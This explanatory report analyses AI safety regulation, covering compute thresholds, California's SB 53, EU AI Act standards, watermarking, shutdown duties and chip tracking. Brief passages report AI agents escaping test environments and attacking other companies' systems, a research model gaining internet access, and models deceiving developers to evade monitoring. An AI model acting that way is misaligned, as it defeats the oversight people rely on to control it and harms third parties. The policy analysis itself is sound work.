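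Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually reveal dangerous tendencies that tests of its behaviour miss. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its model monitors, but Jack Lindsey reports in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A legislator could require companies to use these tools, but could not yet sensibly use their readings as the test of whether a model is safe.

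In one case, though, the US government has chosen a capability as the trigger. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June, requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

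Hacking is easier to measure than many other dangers. Testers can set up a vulnerable computer and see whether a model breaks into it, but they can't safely have someone build a biological weapon with a model's help to see whether the weapon works. The order therefore fits the idea that governments regulate a danger more directly once they can measure it. Its timing, though, had more to do with alarm than with measurement. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that officials became alarmed in April, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws.

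A classified benchmark has almost none of the qualities California's legislators wanted. A developer can't work out in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't check the decision. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by September. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things still unclear. Measuring the danger directly made the rule more relevant to hacking but much harder for others to see and apply.

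### Safety plans, incident reports and audits

Because officials can't measure how safe a model is, the state laws are mostly management-based rules. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk" and how it protects its models' weights. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

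The framework must also set out the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. California law therefore involves capability thresholds, but companies choose them. The state can check whether a company has published a framework and followed it without itself deciding how much hacking ability is too much. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

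The penalties are also small for the companies involved. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. In New York, a repeat violation can cost $3 million.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required transparency from large developers and also barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The rewritten law dropped the ban and kept the duties to publish and report.

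An accepted test of unreasonable risk would have answered Hochul's objection, so the lack of one may have weakened the rule. But she also wanted New York's law to match California's, and companies had their own reasons to oppose a ban. The memorandum doesn't show that she would have accepted the ban if a test had existed.

A government can use incident reports to learn what happened after a company's plans failed. How much it learns depends on which incidents companies must report. Amendments to California's SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that caused harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, a company must report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if no one is hurt, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

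The narrower definition is simpler to apply because an injury is easier to establish than a near miss, but it leaves out many of the warnings a government would most want. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by asking officials how to extend the reporting duty to such losses of control (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

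Audits could make company documents more reliable. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large developers. An auditor can compare a company's plan with its records even without a good test of danger. Judging whether the plan is adequate is harder, because that requires a standard the company did not write.

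California is building a system for outside assessment of AI through two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that officials must publish the criteria for the assessing organisations by May 2027 and finish key work on the register by December.

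Some supporters see company documents as a first stage of regulation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. If that works, today's reports will help regulators learn what to measure, and later rules could set limits on outcomes. The approach could fail if companies describe their tests so differently that nobody can combine the results.

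### What the tools could not do in 2023 and 2024

Three studies compared what policymakers asked for with what researchers knew how to do. Shen and colleagues examined two government purchasing checklists, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. They grouped the technical requirements under headings such as data, monitoring, explanation and privacy, and for each asked what experts could already check, what needed new AI research and what needed help from other fields.

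Monitoring was fairly easy once someone had chosen a measure and a limit, because software could raise an alarm when a system's output moved outside its normal range. But watching many measures at once produced more false alarms, and researchers had no general way to certify where a system would work well. Other requirements needed judgements that software could not make. For example, a healthcare program might predict patients' costs accurately but treat cost as a proxy for illness. It would then underestimate how ill people were in groups with poor access to care, because less had been spent on treating them.

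Canada did not limit its directive to requirements it could verify. The directive took effect in 2019, and four years later Shen and colleagues found that experts could check only part of it. They warned that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection", and argued that developers should design AI systems so that regulators can check them. Lessig made a similar point about redesigning the internet.

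*Position* found similar gaps between what laws and official plans asked for and what technology could fully deliver. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, but many risks had no evaluations. The US order asked companies how they protected their models' weights, although security against leaks was still poor.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) turned these gaps into a research agenda. It sorted the problems by what a regulator might need to do, such as assess a system or verify a claim, and by whether the target was data, computing, models or their use. It also described how technical work can help by revealing that a problem needs a rule, helping officials choose between rules, or making a rule enforceable. The first comes closest to the idea that tools shape what governments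 want, but the paper's evidence concerns missing tools rather than changes in officials' aims.

Some of the gaps have narrowed since then. Government testers now have access to unreleased models, hacking benchmarks are good enough for a federal order to rely on one, and companies use tools that read models' internal activity. But developers control much of the access, tests for other dangers are less mature, and the internal tools are not reliable enough to replace other safeguards. The compute thresholds still depend on developers' own calculations, a problem California implicitly acknowledged when it gave instructions to look for definitions that outsiders can verify.

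### Are regulators looking only where the light is?

Critics compare relying on compute thresholds to searching for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The comparison is partly fair, because the relationship between computing power and capability keeps changing.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, but only Llama's training compute was above the EU's threshold.

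Researchers working with Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with only 10²⁵ FLOP about 27 months later. The researchers' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which means a tenfold fall would take between 17 and 47 months. Across that whole range, a fixed computing threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

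Distillation can make computing power a worse proxy. The smaller model benefits from the computing used to train the larger one, but its own total may be far below the threshold. The EU's preamble counts the computing that developers use to generate synthetic training data, which covers part of the process, but it does not add the computing used to train the larger model. New York's original bill addressed distillation more directly, so the weakness was well known when legislators adopted the simpler definition.

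Training compute also leaves out the computing done while a model is in use. A model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer before answering, or if many copies work together. Neither changes its training compute, so two companies could get very different results from the same model. Regulators could in principle set a threshold for computing during use, but the developer could not determine the amount before release because it would depend on what customers did.

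The strongest defense of compute thresholds is that regulators only need them to choose which models to examine more closely. A threshold can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models and includes some harmless ones, as long as a better assessment follows. The EU's system partly works this way, since developers above the threshold can challenge their model's classification and the Commission can add models below it. The American state laws have no comparable second step. If a model is trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, its developer has few duties under them, however well the model performs in tests.

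Compute is also known early, so a regulator can ask for a safety plan while a company is still training a model. This advantage matters most for rules about training, since a government could also use evaluations in a rule about releasing a finished model.

Governments can also update the computing threshold, some more easily than others. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a State Assembly analysis. The final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes, so legislators would have to vote on any update. In SB 53, legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may become catastrophically dangerous and that they may then need to act again.

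An update could raise or lower the threshold, depending on its aim. To keep catching models with a given ability, a government would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. But companies are also using more computing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, and a government that wanted to watch only the most advanced developers would have to raise it. In July 2026 Mondaq reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

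In September 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, partly because a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposes much lighter duties. A crude threshold does less damage when it leads only to reporting.

After the escapes and attacks of 2026, Newsom moved back towards stronger controls. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes his proposals of 18 November, which include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. His September order had asked experts whether requiring a shutdown mechanism was technically feasible, so he wanted the tool before he knew whether it would work. The incidents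 seem to have changed his aims more than any improvement in measurement did.

Newsom also wants the power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Training compute is a poor guide to this, because the same number of operations could produce a model designed by people or by another model. To enforce a cap, California would need to find out whether people or a model did a company's design work.

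## What happens when an AI rule arrives before the means to comply?

Companies already knew how to write safety plans, so California's SB 53 could take effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. Other AI rules demand things that companies can't yet fully deliver. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy that nobody had defined. It also requires companies to mark AI-generated content, although people can often remove the marks. In 2024 California's legislature voted to require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but no developer can shut down a copy that someone else runs on their own computer.

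### Why the EU's technical standards were late

The AI Act classes a system as *high-risk* if it is a safety component in a product such as a medical device, or if people use it in certain sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The developer of a high-risk system must control risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The law describes most of these duties in general terms. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) points out that the Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number, so whoever tests the system has to choose one.

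EU product law usually leaves such choices to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to use them. But once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a company that follows it can presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the law itself and hope regulators agree.

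The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver AI standards by April 2025. The request came more than a year before the EU published the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, shows that a second request moved the deadline to August 2026. The duties on many high-risk systems were due to begin that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if they had met the new deadline.

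According to the presentation, the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Participants from more than 20 countries also had to agree. A standard defines what counts as good enough, and a software company and a consumer group may have very different views on that.

The standards bodies then took shortcuts. They postponed all new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 they asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. The law firm CMS (2025) reported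 that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. The concern has persisted, as reflected in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first listed standard on 19 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company following it is presumed to comply only with the AI Act's article on that subject. The standard helps a company organise its work, but it doesn't determine how accurate a hiring program must be.

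Companies could have set their own pass marks until standards were available. Paul and Nandy wrote 43 automatic checks for the AI Act's technical requirements and tested them on two business systems, one of them high-risk. The checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75 per cent less labour. Two systems are a small sample, and a company that sets its own pass mark can set it low. Still, the result suggests that companies could comply without standards, though compliance was riskier and more expensive.

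### Should the start date wait for the standards?

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed delaying the high-risk duties until the Commission confirmed that companies had enough standards, guidelines or other support. The duties would begin six months after that confirmation for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 12 months after it for systems covered by product safety law. Even without confirmation, they would begin by a fixed final date.

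| Commission confirms that support is ready | Duties start for stand-alone systems | Duties start for systems in products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under this design, a company that wanted to put off the duties would gain from late standards. If the support could have been ready by December 2026, stalling could have delayed the duties by up to six months for stand-alone systems and eight for products. Businesses take part in the committee that writes the standards, so a company could slow a draft simply by sending fewer experts or raising more objections.

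The Commission had some protection against stalling. It could have relied on its own guidelines instead of waiting for the committee, and a spokesperson had told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might provide temporary alternatives. The final dates also limited what anyone could gain by stalling. However, companies would have found it hard to plan, because nobody could have known the start date until the Commission made its decision.

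PPC Land (2026) reports that the European Parliament's committees rejected the mechanism by 101 votes to 9 in March 2026 because of this uncertainty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the member states also wanted fixed dates. Negotiations collapsed in late April, but the two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. These were the latest start dates in the Commission's proposal, so the legislators removed only the possibility of an earlier start.

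With fixed dates, late standards no longer postpone the duties. A company on the committee that expects to comply in December 2027 would want a standard to follow, so it has a reason to help finish one by then. This holds only if the company believes the date is final. An industry that expects another postponement has less reason to prepare, as with the car emission deadlines of the 1970s. The EU has given companies some reason to doubt the date, because the new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original duties were due to begin. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) nevertheless advises companies not to count on a further extension.

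Fixed dates also put most of the burden of late standards on companies, including many that have no influence over the committee. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret "appropriate", but a small one may struggle to. Under the law's preamble, the Commission should have support ready in time, but the preamble sets no penalty if it fails. Fixed dates are probably better for getting the standards finished, but the Commission's version would have been easier on small companies if the standards had slipped by a few months.

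The delay had other causes besides the lack of standards. Governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. Political pressure to reduce the burden on business also contributed. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the law to a call by EU leaders in 2024 for a "simplification revolution", which has produced ten packages of changes to laws on subjects including farming and defence. The Commission expected its AI proposal to save €297 million to €433 million. The Commission also proposed to relieve companies of the duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, a duty that did not depend on technical standards.

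The missing standards are therefore good evidence about when the EU wanted its rules to apply, but much weaker evidence about how strict it wanted them to be. The law mostly kept the requirements. But a temporary delay can have a permanent effect, because many systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. A company that sells one unit of a model before that date can keep selling identical units afterwards. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to put stand-alone systems on the market under this exemption, and 12 more months for products.

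The same law shows how quickly the EU can act when a danger alarms its legislators. Member states and the Parliament added a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child abuse. The negotiators took it up in March 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. If a system was not designed for this purpose, its developer breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble mentions filters and training a model to refuse, which developers already used. These tools helped legislators define what a developer must do, but they wanted the ban because "nudification" apps were spreading.

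### How to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires developers to ensure that machines can detect their systems' output as artificial. The two main methods for doing this fail in different ways.

A *statistical watermark* hides a pattern in the content itself. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each word, a program uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words and calculate

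z = (G − T/2) / (½√T)

where T is the number of words and G is the number of green ones. Ordinary text should contain about half green words, which gives a z of around zero.

If 130 words out of 200 are green, z is about 4.2, a score that unmarked text would reach by chance only about once in 90,000 passages. If someone then replaces half the words at random, only about a quarter of the word pairs survive, because the test for each word also depends on the word before it. The expected number of green words drops to 107.5 and z to about 1.1, which roughly one unmarked passage in seven would reach. The text would have to be 16 times as long to give the original confidence.

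Short answers and passages with only one natural wording, such as famous quotations, are hard to mark. For pictures, a program makes tiny changes to the pixels, and a detector learns to recognise them even after cropping or compression. Either way, the developer must decide who may use the detector. If only the developer has it, others must trust the result. If it is public, people can keep editing a file until the mark disappears.

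*Signed metadata* is a record attached to a file that states, for example, which AI system made it and when. The software hashes the content and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature, which no longer matches if someone changes the content or the record. A valid signature is therefore good evidence of where a file came from, without the false alarms that trouble statistical watermarks. But anyone can delete the record, and many programs do so automatically when they save a copy, so people can infer almost nothing from a missing signature.

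The AI Act deals with these weaknesses through a *feasibility clause*, wording that makes a legal duty depend on what is technically possible. Marks must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of costs and the state of the art. The EU could therefore adopt the rule in 2024 even though no available mark survived every edit. The duty should also become stricter as the technology improves, without a new law.

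A feasibility clause can also discourage progress, because a developer that demonstrates a more robust watermark may raise the standard regulators expect of the whole industry, including itself. As in Puller's model, though, a developer with a better watermark than its rivals might still welcome the stricter standard.

The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for systems already on the market. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had proposed giving older systems until February 2027, while the Parliament preferred November 2026. Usable tools already existed, which may be why the delay was four months instead of 16. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that other transparency duties got no extra time. These include telling people they are talking to a chatbot and visibly labelling *deepfakes*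 (realistic but false images, audio or video), neither of which requires new technology.

The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* predicts will become a benchmark for regulators and customers. According to the first draft, from December 2025, no single technique is enough, so developers should combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark. Following the code does not create a presumption of compliance, so it gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard would.

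### Marking rules in China and California

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. A 2025 amendment set August 2026 as the start date for California's law, which covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Images, audio and video |
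| Hidden mark | Robust as far as feasible | Metadata compulsory, watermarks encouraged | Very hard to remove, as far as feasible |
| Visible label | Users of AI must label deepfakes | Required where content could mislead the public | Developers must offer users the option |
| Online platforms | No duty under Article 50 | Must check metadata and label content | Must show origin data from 2027 |

China made metadata labels compulsory, a weaker method but a readily available one. Any developer can write a line of metadata, and an inspector can easily check that it is there. The EU and California instead asked for a durable mark and included feasibility clauses that excuse developers when the technology is inadequate. China's choice fits the idea that governments require what they can check, but the EU and California rules suggest that governments sometimes state the result they want and wait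 for the tools to improve.

Chinese platforms must also label a file as suspected AI content if they find traces of generation but no metadata. This partly makes up for the mark's weakness, though it depends on classifiers that can make mistakes. The rules also forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels, which the technology can't prevent.

### How well do the marks survive?

The Washington Post tested signed metadata in October 2025 by uploading an AI-generated video that carried it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. Nobody had tried to remove the metadata, but ordinary uploading was enough to lose it or keep it from viewers.

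Han and colleagues found in 2025 that paraphrasing a passage, or translating it into another language and back, made Google's SynthID text watermark much harder to detect. A student or translator might do either without intending to hide anything.

Image watermarks generally survive cropping and compression better than deliberate attacks, because developers train the detectors on altered pictures. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes a program that removes watermarks without using any information about how they work. After the attack, the best detection rate among the schemes tested was 43 per cent.

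Combining the methods helps. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers considered 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and favoured linking signed metadata to a watermark. If a platform deletes the metadata, the watermark can then lead back to a stored copy.

Users of open-weight models can avoid many marks. A watermark added while the model is choosing words comes from a separate program, not from the weights, so anyone who runs the model can leave that program out. Users of the first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its watermark by removing one line of code.

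These results suggest that marking rules will work best on content from people who don't mind others knowing that they used AI. The rules could still help a newspaper check where a picture came from, for example. But a fraudster can paraphrase a text, strip the metadata or use an open-weight model. Every large developer could therefore fully comply with Article 50(2), and the rule could still miss much of the deception that made governments want it.

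### Shutting down a model

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version that the developer controlled.

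The bill's earlier wording did not clearly limit the duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not comply, and legislators narrowed the definition. The final wording therefore required less because developers had no tool for intervening in other people's copies.

The narrower duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, which could be numerous. At two bytes each, the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A developer that had published such a model could meet the shutdown duty by switching off its own servers, while thousands of other copies kept running. It could also comply this way if the weights had been stolen and were running elsewhere. SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down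 the machines their customers used for AI. This could have stopped some of the copies the developer didn't control, but not those on private machines or in other countries.

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it targeted the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings, not because copies are difficult to recall. By November 2026 he wanted emergency shutdown powers himself.

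Developers can now do more inside their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI did both without SB 1047, which is some evidence that, after a serious scare, companies will build a shutdown tool without a law requiring it.

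Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person but slow for some AI systems. Paul and Nandy describe an adviser program that can look up information, assess a risk and make a recommendation in under two seconds. At that pace, it could make about 17 more recommendations between the halt order and the stop. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, so a fast shutdown helps little if nobody notices the problem for an hour.

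The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. However, developers don't have to build oversight measures into the system if that isn't technically feasible. Paul and Nandy argue that the rule assumes a person has time to intervene, which is often untrue of AI agents that carry out many steps on their own.

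They suggest choosing the form of oversight according to an action's possible consequences. The system would wait for human approval before doing anything irreversible, such as sending a payment. It could take less serious actions immediately and queue them for review. For routine actions, people would check a random sample. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer has to check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Sampling takes relatively little work, but it finds mistakes only after the system has made them.

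The Omnibus postponed this oversight duty along with the other high-risk rules. Italy has added criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The penalties took effect in September 2026, more than a year before the EU's oversight duty begins.

### Is it better to wait for evidence?

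After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI rules should rest on evidence and that governments should try to produce more of it. A rule based on a poor understanding of the technology may impose large costs without reducing the danger. It may also be hard to remove once companies and agencies have adapted to it.

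The report accepts simulations, experiments and the history of other technologies as evidence, and does not recommend waiting until people get hurt. It warns that delay could be very harmful if the more extreme predictions about AI are right. It recommends that governments start with public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reports. SB 53 adopted much of this approach.

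*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating AI can prevent that proof from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the information about their models and can choose what to publish. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are already happening and simple to measure, so a government that waits for strong evidence will tend to neglect unfamiliar dangers. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, according to the paper, called for more evidence to delay regulation.

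They also want evidence, and they propose 15 goals for rules that would help to produce it, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting shutdown procedures. The California experts recommend several similar measures. The two sides disagree more about the burden of proof for stricter rules, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a danger has a 30 per cent chance of being real, and a rule costing 10 a year would prevent harm of 30 a year if it is. In the first year the expected benefit is 9, so the expected net loss is 1. But if the reports the rule requires would reveal within that year whether the danger is real, the government could then keep the rule if it is and repeal it if not. Keeping the rule would gain 20 a year for the next nine years, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 20 × 9 = 54, which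 easily justifies the initial loss.

If independent research would reveal the same thing within a year, the government does slightly better by waiting, because it still gets the 54 and avoids the loss of 1. So the case for acting early depends heavily on whether the evidence would appear without a rule. It also depends on whether the government could really repeal the rule, and on how much damage a real danger could do in the first year.

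The EU's experience with standards gives some support to Casper and his co-authors. CEN and CENELEC had set up their AI committee in 2021, but the Commission's request gave it a list of standards to write and a deadline. If the EU had waited for finished standards before passing the AI Act, few people might have had a reason to finish them. But the case also supports the California experts' concern about cost, because companies spent two years preparing for a date that the EU changed at the last moment.

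Shutdown tools are a harder case. OpenAI developed its 35-second system without SB 1047, so a government that waited would have learned that such a tool was possible, but only because OpenAI chose to publish the figure. A duty to document shutdown procedures would give officials comparable information about other developers, and companies could comply even if they had not yet built a fast way to stop their models.

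## Did chip tracking technology lead to chip tracking laws?

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Congress is now close to requiring checks that exported chips have not ended up in China, and tracking software is one way to make those checks.

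Chip tracking is probably the most direct test in AI of whether a monitoring tool can lead to a law. The tracking method and the bill developed over the same three years, and lawmakers and companies argued openly about whether the method worked. But the smuggling and a scandal at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, were also reasons to pass a law.

### Measuring distance with a delay

*Location verification* means checking where an AI chip is. GPS is a poor way to do it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and that researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

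*Delay-based* location verification relies instead on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The proof depends on a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. If the reply arrives t seconds after the server sent its message, the chip can be no further away than

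d = ct/2

where c is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

Light travels 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. If a chip replies to a server's request within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal travelled by fibre. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so such a reply to a server there would rule out the chip being on the mainland, but wouldn't show whether it was in Malaysia or Singapore.

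A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. But replies are slow even without tampering, because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai, which takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Even at the speed of light in fibre, a 356-millisecond delay shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth.

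Officials have to choose how much delay to allow. IAPS tested the method on real delays and thought that a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might wrongly fail chips more than half the time. A more generous limit could let smuggled chips just across a border pass. IAPS estimated that a private fibre line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A chip in Kaliningrad could use that line to reply as quickly as one in Gdansk with an ordinary connection.

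Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts location accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres.

The method also fails completely in some situations. A chip in a warehouse can't respond, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests adding video or on-site inspections. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make a different machine in an approved country respond in its place. An owner could also block the signals. When a chip doesn't respond, officials learn only that they should ask about it, and some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the internet for security.

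Location also doesn't show who is using a chip, since a Chinese company can rent computing from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any chips. A newer technique can identify the type of chip used to train a model, but not where the chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes how the research group UnemploymentLabs studied the random numbers from which a model's training starts. The chip's processing units generate these numbers together, and the pattern depends on the number of units, which is 132 in Nvidia's Hopper chips and 148 or 152 in the newer Blackwell chips. The group found Blackwell patterns in several Chinese models with open weights, but couldn't tell whether the chips had been smuggled or just rented.

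### A cheap method and a bill

In January 2024 CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that controls built into chips "could widen the space of possible agreements and policies". It was thinking partly of treaties, for which chips might report how much computing a training run had used. This argument is very close to the idea that tools shape what governments want, and it came from people who hoped to influence US policy. Later that year IAPS estimated that a software-only tracking scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommended that chip companies try this on the chips most at risk of smuggling.

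In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said he would propose a chip tracking law. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster said the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts agreed, and two people familiar with Google's operations said the company already tracked its own AI chips. Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said that "the technology to do it already exists". Nvidia, however, had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them.

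Moolenaar came close to saying that Congress should require tracking because it can. But lawmakers were also reacting to reports of smuggling and to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had used banned Nvidia chips, according to one analysis firm. The government also had little other information to guide enforcement. Tim Fist, a former engineer now at another think tank, told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, had "no idea" which chips abroad to investigate first. Even knowing which country a chip was in would have helped a great deal.

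Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* that month. The bill (Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This first requirement therefore depended on what was possible on that date, whereas the EU's duty to mark AI content grows stricter as technology improves. The sponsors weren't initially trying to force the development of new technology, but they wanted a study of stronger measures for later, including ways to change how smuggled chips work.

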